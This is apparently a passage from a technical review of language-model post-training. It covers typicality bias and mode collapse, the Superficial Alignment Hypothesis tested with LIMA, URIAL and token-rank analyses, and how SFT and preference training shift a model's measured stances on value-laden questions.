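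Image models can lose variety too. In one user study, the untuned model FLUX got 26.7% of the votes for variety of tone, and a version tuned by reinforcement learning got 7.7% (*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the collapse to the annotators. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar, and that text seems truer and better to them when it is easy to process. Annotators with this "typicality bias" would favour conventional answers even when unusual ones were just as useful.

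### A reward for being typical

To model the bias, Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

r(x) = r_true(x) + α log p(x),

where r_true is the real usefulness of the answer x and α is the strength of the bias. The base model's log-likelihood, log p(x), stands in for how conventional the answer is. (They also include a term that depends only on the prompt, which has no effect on the result.)

The optimum of preference fine-tuning is proportional to p(x) exp(r(x)/β). With this reward, the exponential contains exp(α log p(x)/β), which equals p(x)^(α/β). The optimum is therefore proportional to

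p(x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x)/β).

If α is positive, the exponent on p is greater than 1. Raising probabilities to such a power and rescaling them sharpens the distribution, making likely answers more likely and unlikely ones less likely.

The typicality term favours whatever the model already produces most, even when the model fits its data perfectly, whereas a discriminator's reward vanishes at that point.

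Suppose a model knows three equally good jokes and tells them as often as people do. With α = 0.5, the bias has these effects:

| | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model and human text | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| β = 0.5 (exponent 2) | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| β = 0.1 (exponent 6) | 95.2% | 4.4% | 0.4% |

The bias can also outweigh a real difference in quality. Suppose joke C is better than the others by 0.2 units of reward, and β = 0.1. Fine-tuning on unbiased judgments would raise its share from 20% to 65%, but fine-tuning on biased ones would lower it to 3%.

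### How large is the bias?

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer with the higher likelihood tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 using likelihoods from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of about 0.07. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

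The formula for the exponent uses the log-probability of the whole answer, but the researchers fitted α to the average per token, so these numbers must be converted first. For answers of 100 tokens, a coefficient of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.0057 on the total. With β = 0.1, the exponent is then 1.057, rather than the 6.7 that the unconverted coefficient would give. The extra 0.057 is still enough to matter for long answers. If one answer is 20 nats more likely than another, it roughly triples the odds of the likelier answer over the other.

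Equally correct answers can also differ in usefulness. One may be clearer or more complete, and a base model may assign a higher probability to clear writing. Some of α could then reflect a reasonable preference for clarity.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a broader check with five base models and 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets. The preferred answer was the more likely one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. These comparisons didn't control for correctness, so the more likely answers may have been better. GPT-4 supplied the judgements for one dataset, UltraFeedback, so human psychology can't directly explain the pattern there.

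### What a different prompt recovers

If a model has collapsed onto its most likely answer to each prompt, a different kind of prompt might bring out more of the answers it can produce. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking for several answers with a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer at a time.

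Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model's poems differed in meaning from one another at successive stages of training. The base model scored 45.4%. With ordinary prompts, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, which is 24% of the base model's score. With the new prompt, the DPO model kept about 67% of the base model's score, so much of the variety was still available after preference training.

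The gain may come from asking for several answers rather than from asking for probabilities, though. When people rated the variety of jokes from 1 to 4, ordinary prompting scored 1.83, asking for five jokes scored 2.93, and asking for five with probabilities scored 3.01. Adding probabilities made a larger difference for poems, raising the score from 2.07 to 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for answers with probabilities did about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse.

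A model that writes five jokes in one reply can also avoid repeating the earlier ones, so a varied list needn't reflect the base model's distribution. Zhang and colleagues got better evidence by asking Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with probabilities. The average probabilities closely matched how often each state appeared in a large pretraining corpus, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

### Variety lost before preference training

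The Tülu results also limit how much typicality bias can explain. About 71% of the total drop under ordinary prompting occurred during SFT, before the model had trained on any preference pairs.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found that the stage at which models lost variety varied with the training data. They generated 16 answers per prompt from versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. In the "Think" line, whose SFT data came from two other models, SFT removed 62% of the base model's variety and DPO only another 4%. In the "Instruct" line, which had more varied SFT data, SFT removed 38% and DPO another 23%. Reinforcement learning on other rewards, applied directly to the base model, preserved 93% of its variety.

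Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, suggest that models learn to write uniformly from narrow SFT data. In their experiments, models that fitted the SFT data better wrote less varied stories, and training on more SFT examples reduced variety further. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied ones.

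Here too, whether this loss counts as misfit depends on the choice of q. A model that becomes as narrow as its SFT examples fits those examples better but fits the range of text on the web less well.

### Why sharpening is neither repair nor values

Sharpening can appear to fix a model's faults because each faulty output is often unlikely on its own. Suppose the base model tells the three jokes in the same proportions as before but produces garbled text 10% of the time, spread evenly over 100 different strings. Squaring the probabilities cuts the garbled share to 0.03%. Judges would see a more coherent model, although the change used no information about which outputs were garbled.

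Mild sharpening can improve the overall fit. In this example, it lowers KL(q‖π) from 0.105 to 0.062 nats. But an exponent of 6 raises it to 1.04 nats, because the model then almost never produces two of the jokes. Repair would remove the garbled text and keep all three jokes in their original proportions.

A discriminator could detect the lost variety even though every joke looks human. In the original example, which has no garbled text, a discriminator could classify 73% of individual jokes correctly when the exponent is 6, by labelling joke A as the model's and the other two as human. The repair term is zero in that example, and can be negative in others, so all 0.51 nats of movement count toward the preference component. That component includes more than values, since these judges had no preference about what the jokes said.

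Karouzos and colleagues found that, on tasks with checkable answers, the loss of wrong answers explained some but not all of the drop in variety. When they compared only correct answers, 38% of the drop remained on a programming benchmark and 83% remained on a test of following format instructions.

Sharpening can also look like a change in values. Suppose a base model supports some policy in 60% of its answers and opposes it in 40%. Raising those shares to the power of 6 and renormalizing increases support to 92%. The answers now look like a firm stance, even though the annotators cared only about conventional wording. Researchers who measure stances need to distinguish this effect from a preference for the policy itself.

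### Comparing with a cooler model

Researchers can test the effect of sharpening without preference data by lowering the untuned model's sampling temperature T. This raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T, so the model produces likely continuations more often. If it then wins as many comparisons as the preference-tuned model, sharpening is enough to explain the gain. For a fair test, researchers would lower the temperature until the two models' answers were equally varied.

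Temperature sharpens one token at a time, while the formula sharpens whole answers, and the results can differ. Suppose a model starts its answer with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time. "Yes" is followed by one of ten equally likely endings, and "No" always has the same ending. At a temperature of 0.5, "Yes" rises to 69%. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers instead raises "No" to 82%, because the probability of "Yes" is split ten ways.

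Best-of-n selection by likelihood is closer to the formula. The untuned model writes n answers, and the researcher keeps the one the model gives the highest probability. With n = 4, the three jokes get shares of 93.8%, 6.1% and 0.2%, much like those at an exponent of 6. Since longer answers have lower total probabilities, this method favours short ones unless the candidates have similar lengths.

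Karouzos and colleagues provide a partial version of the temperature control. They sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the base model's recommended setting is 1.0. On a creative-writing task, an AI judge still preferred the fully trained Think and Instruct models to the base model in more than 97% of comparisons. SFT may account for most of that advantage, because the base model had never learned to follow instructions. Isolating the effect of preference training would require comparing the DPO model with the SFT model sampled at a lower temperature.

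The reverse test is to raise the tuned model's temperature. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that much of the probability then goes to invalid continuations instead of valid but neglected ones. This would be expected if sharpening had suppressed errors and unusual answers together. A preference for typical text probably doesn't explain another of their examples. Asked for a random city, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile", which is hardly the most common city in human writing.

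### Collapse with unbiased judges

Variety can disappear even if the reward represents people's preferences exactly. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider a case where 51% of people prefer one of two answers. Maximising the reward with no KL penalty makes the model give the majority's answer every time. A weak penalty has a similar effect. If the base model gives the two answers equally often, the majority answer's share is 51% when the penalty's weight, β, is 1, 60% when it is 0.1, and 98% when it is 0.01.

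A strong penalty creates a different problem, because the tuned model keeps the base model's imbalance. At β = 1, the tuned model's odds are the base model's odds multiplied by the odds that people prefer the answer. If the base model favours one answer by 99 to 1 and 70% of people prefer the other, the tuned model still gives the first answer 98% of the time. Xiao, Li and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the model ignores minority preferences almost completely.

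They found such lopsided odds when they sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B. The model often gave one answer a vastly higher probability than the other, possibly because the answers differed in length. But we can infer little about the odds between two opinions from the odds between two exact strings, since people can word either opinion in many ways.

The proposed remedy replaces the KL penalty with a reward for variety, so that the model gives answers in proportion to people's preferences. On the small model OPT-1.3B, the basic version produced unreadable text because the base model's likelihoods no longer kept it coherent. The text's perplexity was about 2,340, compared with 7 for ordinary RLHF, and high perplexity usually indicates unnatural writing. A revised version keeps the penalty for very unlikely answers. It brought the two models tested 29% and 41% closer to the reward model's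 preferences than ordinary RLHF did.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising average reward and treats the KL penalty as counteracting it. Both accounts are consistent with the formula for the optimal policy, since a small β exaggerates differences in reward and a large one preserves the base model's imbalances. But neither explains sharpening among equally good answers, because the formula leaves their relative probabilities unchanged at any β when their rewards are equal. A typicality bias is one possible explanation. Small errors in the reward model could also cause collapse, but onto whichever answer it happened to overrate.

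### Models that are too varied

Fine-tuning need not cause mode collapse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures variety by how often two independent answers to the same prompt match. It divides the model's match rate by the human rate, so a ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform and one below 1 means it is too varied. In the joke example, the match rate is 38% for people and 91% at an exponent of 6, a ratio of 2.4.

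They tested four instruction-tuned models on three opinion surveys, asking each model to answer as a member of a given demographic group. Three of the models were too uniform, with median ratios from 1.6 to 2.9. After SFT on roughly 3,000 or more human answers, all four had median ratios within 10% of 1 on every survey. Training on fewer answers could make a model worse. The fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to the human level, but its ratio rose as high as 2.2 on one survey before it fell back to near 1.

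For programming problems, Skobelev and colleagues measured variety by comparing the structure of the programs. The two Qwen models started out more varied than human programmers, and the two Gemma models less varied. SFT on human solutions moved all four closer to the human level. They also prove that the gap between the model's matching rate and the human rate can't exceed the square root of KL(q‖π), where q is the distribution of human answers and π is the model's. A model that fits human answers closely enough must therefore have about as much variety as they do.

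So SFT doesn't inherently cause the narrowing seen in Tülu and Olmo, and training on human answers can restore lost variety without preference labels. To recover, a collapsed language model would have to give unusual answers more often, and judges with a typicality bias might score it lower for that.

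## How much of chat tuning is style and format

A language model can fit human text well and still make a poor assistant. If someone asks it a question, it may write three more, because web pages often list questions together. Chat tuning that only made the model answer in the expected form would please judges a great deal without improving its fit to web text or teaching it any norms.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that chat tuning teaches a model little more than style and format. Their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis holds that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that alignment then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

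### LIMA's 1,000 examples

If the hypothesis is right, a few good examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompts and answers, with SFT and no preference training. They took 400 examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from a collection of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves, in the uniform tone of a helpful assistant.

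Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with five others on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 46% against Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. These figures include ties, so workers preferred GPT-4's answer on the other 57% of prompts. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a version of the same LLaMA model trained on 52,000 examples.

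The result against DaVinci003 doesn't show that RLHF adds nothing, since the two models had different pretraining. LIMA's examples also reflected people's preferences. Zhou and colleagues took top Stack Exchange answers with a score of at least 10 from users' votes, then removed those that were very short or written in the first person. When they trained a smaller model on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers, filtering for quality and style raised its helpfulness by half a point on a six-point scale. Selecting the answers provided some of the information that preference labels would have, as selecting photographs did for RealAlign.

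Zhou and colleagues also found no correlation between the quality of LIMA's answers and how well it predicted held-out text, as measured by perplexity, so they picked the final version by hand.

### Ranking the tuned model's tokens

LIMA suggests that chat tuning needs little data, but it doesn't show what the tuning changes. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined the change one token at a time. They had a tuned model answer a question, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the tuned model's next token. They called the position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

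Lin and colleagues applied this method to three pairs of models, using 1,000 test prompts:

| Base model | Tuned model | Tuning | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-chat | SFT and RLHF | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B | SFT | 82.4% | 12.8% | 4.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | SFT | 82.2% | 12.5% | 5.2% |

Many of the shifted tokens were stylistic, such as "Thank", "Hello", "However" and the marker that ends an answer. Others expressed caution or refusal, such as "cannot" and "sorry". Factual words mostly didn't shift. For example, when asked for the smallest dog breed and given the tuned model's opening words, the base model also ranked "Chihuahua" first. The two models differed most near the start of an answer.

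### Three examples in a prompt

Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour from base models without any training. Their method, URIAL, puts general instructions and three sample exchanges before the user's question, about 1,000 tokens in all. The sample answers are written like a chatbot's, and two of them have a greeting, a numbered list and a friendly ending. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the results from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factuality and safety. The average scores were:

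| Base model | Simple template | URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |

URIAL closed 91% of the gap for Llama-2-7B, while examples with plain, brief answers closed only 18%. When people compared URIAL with the tuned versions of the two stronger models, they called more than 70% of the pairs ties. In the rest, they chose URIAL about twice as often as the tuned model. Lin and colleagues caution that coding, mathematics and agent tasks may still require tuning.

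URIAL's prompt contains norms as well as style. Its instructions forbid harmful content, and one sample answer is a refusal to help someone torture a friend. The instructions and one example about renewable energy raised Llama-2-70B's safety score from 1.50 to 4.88, even though that example contained no refusal. The base model had evidently learned in pretraining how a cautious assistant behaves, and the prompt was enough to bring that behaviour out.

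### Selecting a format is not repair

Suppose a pretrained model fits the web perfectly, and 1% of the text that follows a question there reads like an assistant's answer. Call the set of such answers A. If tuning restricts the model to A and keeps the relative probabilities inside it, the target is

t(x) = p(x)/p(A) for every x in A, and 0 for everything else.

The log ratio log(t/p) is then log 100, or 4.6 nats, for every answer the tuned model gives. Because p already equals q, all of this counts towards the preference component rather than repair, even though the judges may have wanted only a direct answer in a suitable layout.

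Tuning has also worsened the model's fit to the web, since a discriminator could now tell its answers from ordinary web text. Real models show a related loss of fit. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models predicted people's behaviour better than their tuned versions did in almost every comparison.

Whether an improvement in format counts as repair again depends on the choice of q. The same improvement can count as repair if q is the set of SFT examples instead of the web.

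Selection also explains why the largest token shifts come early. At each token, the ratio of the tuned model's probability to the base model's is

P(A | text including the token) / P(A | text before the token),

where P(A | text) is the base model's probability that the text will turn out to be an assistant's answer. If "Thank you for asking!" raises this probability from 1% to 90%, the opening accounts for log 90, or 4.5 of the 4.6 nats. After that, the two models agree almost completely.

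But A could just as well be the set of refusals. If the base model refuses a dangerous request 1% of the time and the tuned model always refuses, the words "I cannot" could account for nearly all of the change, and the rest of the refusal would look unshifted. We'd expect the pattern that Lin and colleagues found whether tuning selected a format or a norm.

In practice, tuning does more than select from the base model's usual answers. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, found that tuned models write longer answers that combine information the base model spreads over several answers. Judges may reasonably prefer these answers because they are more complete, and completeness is neither a matter of layout nor a norm like honesty.

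### A few tokens can decide an answer

Counting shifted tokens gives the first word of a refusal the same weight as a comma. If tuning shifts only the first two tokens of a 100-token refusal, 98% of the tokens are unshifted, but the user gets a refusal where the base model would have complied.

Ranks can hide a reversal in a model's answer. Suppose a base model answers a policy question "Yes" 51% of the time and "No" 49% of the time, and the tuned model always says "No". The base model ranks "No" second, so the position counts as marginal. Lin and colleagues include both marginal and unshifted positions when they report that 92.2% of Llama-2-7B-chat's tokens are among the base model's top three. Ranks also don't show sharpening, since a token can rank first in both models while its probability rises from 40% to 99%.

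Changing a few tokens can greatly affect a model's accuracy in mathematics. The Qwen Pilot Team (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, studied models tuned by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They let the base model write each solution, but took the next token from the tuned model wherever the two models' predictions differed enough. Replacing fewer than 4% of the tokens, about 38 per solution, raised accuracy on a set of competition problems from 8% to 25%, which matched the tuned model. Conversely, replacing about 5% of the tuned model's tokens with the base model's choices lowered accuracy to 8%.

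At the positions where the two models differed most, the tuned model's top-ranked token was among the base model's top three more than 90% of the time. Lin and colleagues' method would have classed nearly all of these positions as unshifted or marginal. This tuning used no preference data, but researchers could run the same swap on refusals or stances to see how many tokens must change to reverse them.

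### Retraining only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. A language model's last layer converts its internal state into a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues froze the rest of the base model and trained only this layer to reproduce the tuned model's next-token probabilities. They counted whatever the layer could learn as superficial, because the layer can change which words the model chooses but not the processing before it.

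They tested the result on harmful requests from AdvBench, on TruthfulQA and on the school math problems in GSM8K. The table, calculated from their scores, gives the share of the tuned model's gain that the new layer recovered.

| Model | Avoiding harmful answers | Truthfulness | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100% | 94% | 53% |
| Llama-2-13B | 100% | 67% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 93% | 74% | 25% |
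| Qwen 3B | 100% | 74% | 38% |

One of their examples shows what the layer couldn't learn. The task is to find the total cost of some pastries. The base model just added up the three prices per dozen. With the new layer, it worked through the problem step by step, like the tuned model, but then added $204, $160 and $330 and got $894. The tuned model gave the correct total, $694. The two answers were in much the same style, and the error was in a single token, the first digit of the total, where the base model preferred 8 and the tuned model preferred 6.

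The 100% safety score is less conclusive than it looks, because the layer's training questions came from the same benchmarks as the test questions. AdvBench also contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

Even a complete recovery wouldn't make safety a matter of style. The new layer can produce refusals only if the base model's internal state already distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. "Superficial" describes where the network changes, and a small change there can still determine whether the model helps someone cause harm.

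The same experiments suggest that a model can learn the format of chat answers without learning to avoid harmful ones. Llama-2-7B gave severely harmful answers to 66% of the AdvBench requests. Training on LIMA's examples raised the rate to 84%, while URIAL's prompt cut it to 7%. Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 examples involved a harmful request, so the model had probably learned to answer requests directly, even harmful ones.

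### Tests from 2026

Part of the dispute over the hypothesis comes from its vague terms. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with a number, the length of the shortest program that gets a given score on a task using a model's weights. The program can contain a prompt, training examples or new weights. On this definition, the hypothesis is that a short program with access to a pretrained model is enough for many complex tasks.

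Some of the programs are very short. Without adaptation, none of the pretrained models tested solved more than 30% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about as long as a short paragraph, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter version needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score, while the post-trained version gained little from programs longer than 10,000 bits. Post-training therefore made the ability much easier to reach, though part of the effect may come from GSM8K's training problems, which were in the post-training data.

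Vergara-Browne and colleagues also criticise Chen and colleagues' definition. They see no reason to call only linear changes superficial, and they found that retraining only the output layer required a long program and gave low accuracy.

Program length is limited evidence about values, because a short program can consist entirely of a norm. The instruction "Never help anyone build a weapon" takes up 256 bits at eight bits per character. The main experiments covered mathematics, translation and following instructions, so they don't show how long a program must be to make a model honest or make it refuse appropriately.

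*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tests whether models' answers reflect the information in their internal states by asking them whether statements, some containing "not", are true. Simple classifiers reading the internal states separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model. Several base models still answered poorly, and post-training corrected this, mainly through changes in the middle layers. But post-training made answers worse on average on a different task, judging whether a person or an AI wrote a German text.

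Laubrock's results agree with the hypothesis in one respect, since the knowledge was present before post-training. But getting a model to say what it internally represents as true is closer to a change in honesty than a change in format, and the changes weren't confined to the last layer.

Some of a chat model's norms may also come from pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models pretrained on more positive text about AI stayed better aligned than others after the same SFT and DPO.

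### Which stage gets the credit

Much of this evidence isn't about preference fine-tuning. LIMA used only SFT, as did two of the three tuned models in Lin and colleagues' token analysis. Llama-2-chat, the main tuned model in Chen and colleagues' experiments, went through both SFT and RLHF, so its gains can't be attributed to either stage alone.

In the token analysis, Llama-2-7B-chat shifted 7.8% of positions and Vicuna 4.8%, although both started from Llama-2-7B. The difference could come from RLHF, but the two models also had different SFT data. Ranking Llama-2-7B-chat's tokens under its own SFT model would better isolate the effect of RLHF.

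Two papers on reasoning applied this kind of analysis to SFT and reinforcement learning separately. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that SFT shifted many tokens, including ones irrelevant to the task, while reinforcement learning shifted fewer, often logical words such as "But" and "So". *The Imitation Game* (2026) also found broader shifts after SFT, many in words related to formatting and description. If chat tuning works the same way, SFT accounts for most of the change in format, and preference fine-tuning makes fewer changes, which a token count could easily miss.

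## When measured values change during post-training

Asking a model value-laden questions throughout its training and recording the positions it takes is a more direct way to detect a change in values than counting shifted tokens. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this in *Value Drifts* and concluded that SFT largely establishes a model's values, while preference training on common datasets rarely changes them. Their figures support the claim about SFT well, but the claim about preference training needs some qualification.

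### 550 questions and three stances

The questions come from PRISM, a dataset for which people in 75 countries wrote prompts about values and controversial subjects. Bhatia and colleagues reworded the prompts as questions, removed purely factual ones and kept 50 on each of 11 topics, including abortion, immigration, climate change and the death penalty. One question is "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?"

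Bhatia and colleagues saved copies of each model, called checkpoints, at regular intervals during training. Each checkpoint answered every question five times. GPT-4o then read each answer and gave probabilities that it supported the topic, was neutral or opposed it. The researchers averaged these probabilities over all the answers on a topic and treated the three averages, which add up to 1, as the model's value on that topic. When two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers, they agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o for 93% of 25,000 answers.

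Drift magnitude is the change in one of these numbers over a stage of training. If 30% of a model's answers on immigration are supportive before SFT and 45% are afterwards, the drift magnitude for support is 0.15. Drift time measures how early the change happens. It is the fraction of the stage's training steps that pass before the number comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest point.

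This measure treats a clumsy answer and an elegant one the same if they take the same position, whereas better writing raises a win rate. But its neutral category combines answers that weigh both sides with answers that decline to discuss the question, and these reflect quite different norms.

### SFT copies the stances in its data

Bhatia and colleagues started with four pretrained models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3. They trained each on WildChat, a dataset of real conversations between people and ChatGPT, and separately on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers that another OpenAI model generated.

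On immigration, training on WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama's share of neutral answers by 0.38, with a drift time of only 0.09. Training the same model on Alpaca raised its neutral share by 0.01 and support by 0.15. The other models and topics showed a similar contrast.

The difference comes from the datasets. Bhatia and colleagues searched both datasets for examples on the same subjects as their questions and classified the stance of each. In WildChat, 72.3% of these examples were neutral, while in Alpaca 67% were supportive. Neither dataset's creators had set out to teach a position on immigration.

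The models acquired their stances by fitting their training data. If q is the SFT data, the change counts as both better fit and a change in expressed values.

The neutral stance may not reflect much of a value, though. When Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of WildChat's neutral examples, 62% resembled refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. A model trained on them could learn to avoid controversial questions without learning to treat both sides fairly.

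### Preference training on common datasets

The next experiments applied DPO and two other kinds of preference training to the SFT models. PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm most associated with RLHF, and it uses a separate reward model. SimPO is a variant of DPO that makes no comparison with the base model. Its loss for a winner w and a loser l is

−log σ(β[ℓ(w) − ℓ(l)] − γ),

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token under the model in training and γ is a margin by which the winner should lead.

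Bhatia and colleagues used about 61,000 preference pairs each from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, a dataset of choices between answers based on helpfulness and harmlessness. The table shows the drift magnitudes after training on UltraFeedback.

| Topic and stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, support | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Abortion, neutral | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration, support | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
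| Immigration, neutral | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate action, support | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| Climate action, neutral | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these drifts as minimal. That fits most of the DPO column, but a rise of 0.27 means that the share of answers supporting climate action grew by about 27 percentage points. SimPO's effect on support for immigration, 0.18, is also slightly larger than the 0.15 that SFT on Alpaca produced in the small Llama model. The short drift times, which they also cite as evidence of little change, only mean that the change came early. The largest SFT shift they highlight also had a short drift time, 0.09.

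Neutral answers became less common in all nine combinations of topic and method. Under PPO and SimPO, support mainly replaced them. Under DPO, opposition mainly replaced them on immigration and climate action, where it rose by 0.10. All three methods used the same preference pairs, so it's hard to attribute these shifts to a consistent political preference in the data. A preference for direct answers could explain them better.

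Suppose a model refuses to answer 42% of the time, gives a balanced answer 28% of the time, supports a policy 25% of the time and opposes it 5% of the time. If preference training makes refusals a third as likely relative to the other responses, support rises from 25% to 35% and the neutral share (refusals plus balanced answers) falls from 70% to 58%, even if the annotators didn't care about the policy.

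### What the pairs contain

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small drifts to a small value gap, meaning that the chosen and rejected answers in a pair usually express similar values. They estimated stance probabilities for each answer and measured the Euclidean distance between the two sets. This distance is 0 for identical stances and about 1.41 when one answer clearly supports the topic and the other clearly opposes it. For most pairs in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, it was close to 0. The answers differed mainly in length, tone and writing style.

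The formula for the preferred target shows why this would leave stances unchanged. If the reward depends only on style, and style is unrelated to stance in the model's answers, reweighting by the reward multiplies the probability of every stance by the same factor, so the target has the same distribution of stances as the base model.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, examined seven preference datasets without deciding in advance what to look for. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes its input with a few active features at a time, broke each difference down into about four features out of a possible 32. A language model described each feature in words, such as "uses emojis". They then used a regression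 to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, controlling for length.

This procedure separates what a dataset can measure from what its annotators prefer. If both answers in every pair are secular, for example, the labels can't show whether annotators prefer secular or traditional values. In PRISM, where the answers came from 21 different models, the features mostly concerned style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. The annotators of another dataset, Community Alignment, had the same instructions, but its creators had asked one model for four answers with diverse values. The features in that dataset included environmental concern, social justice and optimism.

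Some common datasets do contain norms. The table gives the change in win rate associated with a few of the features.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Complies with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14% |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9% |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14% |
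| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19% |
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31% |

LMArena's labels come from visitors to a website that compares chatbots. These visitors usually voted against refusals, even when the other answer contained unsafe material. A reward model trained on their votes picked the safe answer only 8.9% of the time on the safety section of a benchmark, where guessing would score 25%. After Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs that showed the anti-refusal pattern most strongly, the score rose to 46.2%, with no loss on the other sections. A fairly small set of labels can therefore determine whether a reward model favours refusals.

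These findings limit what a small gap in stance can show. HH-RLHF contains a norm about dangerous requests that questions about abortion or immigration would hardly measure. It also penalises uncertainty, and Movva and colleagues warn that this could teach a model to sound overconfident. Their features recovered only 30% of a reward model's improvement over chance on HH-RLHF, compared with an average of 67% across datasets, so most of what drives the choices in HH-RLHF remains unexplained.

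People may also care about values that rarely come up when they compare two answers. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) compared the reasons annotators gave for their choices in HelpSteer 2 with general statements about AI that PRISM's participants wrote before talking to any model. The annotators mostly mentioned directness and correctness. Tone, fairness and safety appeared much more often in the general statements. A preference dataset can therefore contain little information about fairness even if its annotators think fairness is important.

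### Pairs that differ in stance

To test their explanation, Bhatia and colleagues created preference data with a large value gap. They took 9,453 prompts related to their 11 topics from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then wrote two answers to each prompt, one supporting a position and one opposing it. The supporting answer was always marked as preferred in one version of the dataset, and the opposing answer in the other.

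DPO raised the small WildChat-trained Llama's support for immigration by 0.53 when the preferred answers supported it, and raised opposition by 0.46 when the labels were reversed. Preference training can therefore change a model's stance if the pairs differ in stance. Because both versions used the same answers, a general effect of DPO, such as making a model more decisive, can't explain why the stance shifted in the direction of the labels.

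PPO changed the same model's support by only 0.00 and −0.02. The results for all 11 topics are less clear-cut. The table gives the average change in the stance that the labels favoured, calculated from the per-topic results.

| SFT data | Favoured stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Support | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| WildChat | Oppose | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Alpaca | Support | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
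| Alpaca | Oppose | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

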